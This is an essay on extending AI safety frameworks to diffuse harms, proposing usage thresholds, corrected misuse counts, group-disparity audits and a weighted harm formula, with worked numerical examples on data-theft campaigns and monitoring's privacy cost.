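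Diffuse harm depends on how many people use a model and what they do with it, which no test before release can fully show. Anthropic already heads a column of its table "Capability or usage threshold", and Anthropic still listed that version of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. The company applies a usage threshold only to AI systems that might commit sabotage, but it could write one for customers:

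> If misuse of a model seriously affects more than 100,000 people within any 12-month period, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or restrict the relevant feature within 48 hours of finding out.

This clause would probably have applied to Grok in early January 2026. By the lowest estimate, Grok produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, an average of 200,000 a day. Some images showed the same person or were made with the subject's consent, so there were fewer victims than images, but the number of victims probably reached 100,000 quickly. X restricted the feature after nine days. The clause would also cover models no longer at the frontier, such as GPT-4.1 when the attacker in Mexico used it.

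Google DeepMind already updates its risk assessments in light of incidents after a model's release, but only incidents that relate to the domains in its framework. Mass deanonymisation would not clearly relate to any of those domains.

Raman and colleagues show how a threshold for misinformation could account for the way a model is used. Evaluators would estimate how often the model gives false information, how serious an error would be in a particular setting, and how far and fast it could spread. An error rate that is tolerable in advice about house plants might be intolerable in medical advice. If both the risk and the uncertainty were high, evaluators would bar the model from sensitive uses, such as diagnosis, without necessarily stopping its development.

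The trouble with counting observed misuse is that it penalises companies that look for it. Suppose one company finds 60 thieves among its customers and another finds 40. The first company seems to have the bigger problem, but it may simply have better investigators. Auditors could correct for this by opening 100 test accounts at each company that behave like thieves and seeing how many the company catches:

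estimated cases = cases found ÷ share of test accounts caught

If the first company catches 80 of the test accounts and the second catches 20, the first has an estimated 75 real thieves and the second has an estimated 200. The correction depends on how well the test accounts imitate real criminals, so auditors would have to keep changing the accounts.

This method doesn't work for open-weight models, because developers can't see how people use them. Developers would instead have to estimate misuse before release and leave a larger margin for error. For weapons, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the limit about halfway between a novice's abilities and an expert's, especially if the company plans to publish the model's weights.

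Some harms also build up without distinct incidents to count. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes risks that accumulate through the repetition, order, persistence and feedback of people's interactions with AI, even if no single event clearly violates a requirement. It uses social media as a guide for investigating these risks, not as proof that AI has the same effects. A threshold for such risks would have to track a trend, such as the share of regular users who show signs of emotional dependence after six months. Even then, a rise would be weak evidence that AI caused the dependence, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more.

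### Testing the worst-affected group

A threshold based on total harm can miss severe harm to a few people, so a framework could add a separate test for groups. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed thresholds that cover several harms of this kind. In February 2025, they expanded the definition of intolerable risk in their November 2024 draft to cover human rights, inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms. They attribute the change to workshops and to the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice.

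| Kind of harm | What would make the risk intolerable |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | The model exceeds accepted industry limits on bias, and this leads to a substantial disparity in outcomes |
| Manipulation | AI-assisted attacks outpace existing methods of obtaining sensitive information or cloning identities for fraud, or misinformation causes immediate severe harm that could get worse as it spreads |
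| Toxic content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | The model complies with requests for illegal content, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or violations of human rights |

None of these thresholds requires a minimum death toll or dollar loss. A single illegal picture could meet the first condition for toxic content. That low bar suits a harm as serious as child abuse, but someone will eventually trick almost any image model into producing one. A workable version would probably set a maximum failure rate on a standard test and require the developer to fix each failure it finds.

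For discrimination, Raman and colleagues also suggest regular audits that compare outcomes between groups. They write that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. If a bank's model approved loans for 45% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio would be 0.75, below that range.

They warn that the ratio is meaningful only if auditors also check combinations of characteristics. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for loans, and the bank approves 40 young men, 60 older men, 60 young women and 40 older women. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, younger people and older people, so the ratios by sex and by age are both 1. Yet older women get loans at only two-thirds the rate of older men.

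Another weakness of the ratio is that the result can depend on which group's rate is divided by the other's. If one group's rate is 82% of the other's, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, but dividing the other way gives 1.22, which fails. Auditors could avoid this by always dividing the smaller rate by the larger.

It also matters whether auditors count the people who suffer a harm or the people who escape it. In the earlier example, a scam call works on one in 1,000 adults but on one in 50 people with early dementia. Comparing the shares who escape, 98% and 99.9%, gives a reassuring ratio of 0.98. Comparing the shares who lose money gives a ratio of 20. A clause for diffuse harm should count the victims:

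> A harm is severe if it would be severe for the population as a whole, or if it seriously affects more than 1,000 people in a listed group at more than 1.25 times the rate for everyone else.

This would treat the fraud against 50,000 pensioners differently from the fraud against a million workers, even though each costs $1 billion.

With enough groups, though, chance alone will make one look badly affected. An auditor who makes 40 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of at least one. Regulators could reduce false alarms by listing the groups in advance, with advice from people who belong to them, and by asking for a second sample before the clause applies. Auditors would also need to know who belongs to each group, which can mean collecting the information that a privacy threshold is meant to protect. Surveys and complaint statistics by age would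 be safer than labelling every user.

### One formula for a large breach and a campaign

The five changes can work together in one calculation. It adapts the expected-harm model of Anterola and colleagues, replacing dollars with weighted numbers of people:

added harm = sum with AI of (people affected × severity × group weight) − the same sum without AI

The sums cover all relevant incidents over 12 months. Before release, a developer would use expected numbers of people, adjusted for how openly it planned to offer the model. It could replace these with observed numbers after release. One point in the result is the exposure of one ordinary record belonging to one person outside the listed groups.

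Consider two invented cases:

- **One large breach.** Thieves copy the billing details of 100 million people from an insurer. The details have a severity of 1, and 1% of the people belong to a vulnerable group. Investigators think there was an 80% chance that the thieves would have succeeded without AI.
- **A campaign of small ones.** A gang robs 500 clinics with 4,000 patients each, so it affects 2 million people. Their diagnoses have a severity of 10, and 10% of the patients belong to a vulnerable group. Without AI, the gang would have managed only 50 clinics.

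With a group weight of 5, the calculation for the insurer is:

(99 million × 1 × 1) + (1 million × 1 × 5) = 104 million points with AI

104 million − 80% of 104 million = 20.8 million points added by AI

For the clinics, it is:

(1.8 million × 10 × 1) + (0.2 million × 10 × 5) = 28 million points with AI

28 million − 10% of 28 million = 25.2 million points added by AI

The campaign comes out slightly worse, although it affects only a fiftieth as many people. Other assumptions give quite different results:

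| Severity of a diagnosis | Group weight | Chance of the insurer theft without AI | Insurer, million points | Clinics, million points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 20.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 80% | 20.8 | 25.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 21.8 | 34.2 |
| 30 | 5 | 80% | 20.8 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 52.0 | 25.2 |

If the threshold were 25 million points, the clinics would cross it in three of the first five rows and the insurer in none. In the last row the insurer crosses it too, but only because investigators changed their minds about what the thieves could have done without AI. That judgement affects the result here more than the group weight does.

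A developer that could choose the weights after seeing the data could pick ones that produce the result it wants. Someone other than the developer should set the weights in advance, and developers should publish the result for several sets of weights. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

A single total also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises company thresholds for using fixed cut-offs and vague terms such as "significant assistance". It proposes Bayesian networks, which link the uncertain steps in a chain of events and update their probabilities as evidence comes in. Its worked example is phishing, where such a network might connect how persuasive a model's messages are, how many get past spam filters and how many people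 answer them. The threshold could then be a probability, such as a 10% chance that the added harm exceeds 25 million points.

### Missing reports and shared responsibility

If only a quarter of the clinics reported their thefts, the measured harm from the campaign would be 6.3 million points instead of 25.2 million. A regulator could correct for this by dividing by the reporting rate, but usually nobody knows it. If the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the corrected total could range from 12.6 million to 63 million. Surveying a random sample of clinics about thefts would narrow this range, because it would also reach victims who never went to the police.

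Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare an uncertain estimate with a limit. A developer can check whether the average is below the limit or, more strictly, whether the upper end of the range is. With a limit of 50 million points and the range above, the true figure of 25.2 million would pass, but the upper end of 63 million wouldn't. They recommend more research when the range overlaps the limit. This seems right for diffuse harms, since a rule that always used the upper end would penalise developers most for the harms that victims report least.

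Investigators may also not know which model the criminals used, or may find that they used several. In Mexico, the attacker used both Claude and GPT-4.1. A threshold is only used to decide whether each developer should improve its safeguards, so it doesn't have to divide responsibility between them as a court awarding damages would. Each developer could count the whole theft if its model had made it noticeably larger, faster or cheaper. Counting it twice would matter only if someone added the two companies' totals together.

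If nobody can identify which model was used, the developer can instead use its own tests to estimate how much its model would help a typical thief. This is less convincing than evidence from a real crime, but a company can't reduce its score by making its model's involvement harder to trace.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

A developer that looks for thieves among its customers has to examine what everyone else writes. The same formula gives a rough way to weigh this. Suppose a company keeps the conversations of 100 million users to search for patterns of misuse. If the conversations have a severity of 10 and there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals them, the expected harm is 10 million points:

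100 million × 10 × 0.01 = 10 million

To be worthwhile on this measure, the monitoring would have to prevent about 40% of the harm that AI added in the clinic campaign. If better security cut the chance of theft to 0.1%, it would have to prevent only about 4%. A company could further reduce the expected harm from theft by deleting text after a few days and keeping only a record of how many organisations each account had targeted, but the monitoring might then miss a thief who works slowly.

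The calculation leaves out people who stop asking about an embarrassing illness because they know a company is watching.

### Keeping attention on catastrophes

The strongest practical reason to leave safety frameworks as they are is that they were built for the most severe, large-scale risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), many developers already have broad risk management policies and created the frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for those risks. If evaluators had to review phishing and loan approvals alongside biological weapons, that extra scrutiny could become routine.

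Catastrophes already get more attention than diffuse harms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that people find a specific catastrophic event easier to imagine and communicate than harm from widespread daily use. A developer could protect work on both kinds of harm by giving each its own staff and its own consequences for crossing a threshold. Only crossing a catastrophic threshold would stop training, while crossing a diffuse-harm threshold would lead to limits on access, better monitoring or changes to a feature. A low risk score for data theft should never offset a failed test on weapons.

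A company can define "high impact" or add a 12-month counting rule in an afternoon, and can reuse much of the evidence from its cyber tests. But group audits and estimates of lost privacy need new data and specialists. A small developer that couldn't afford these without cutting its biological tests should keep those tests and leave the audits to a regulator until it can pay for both.
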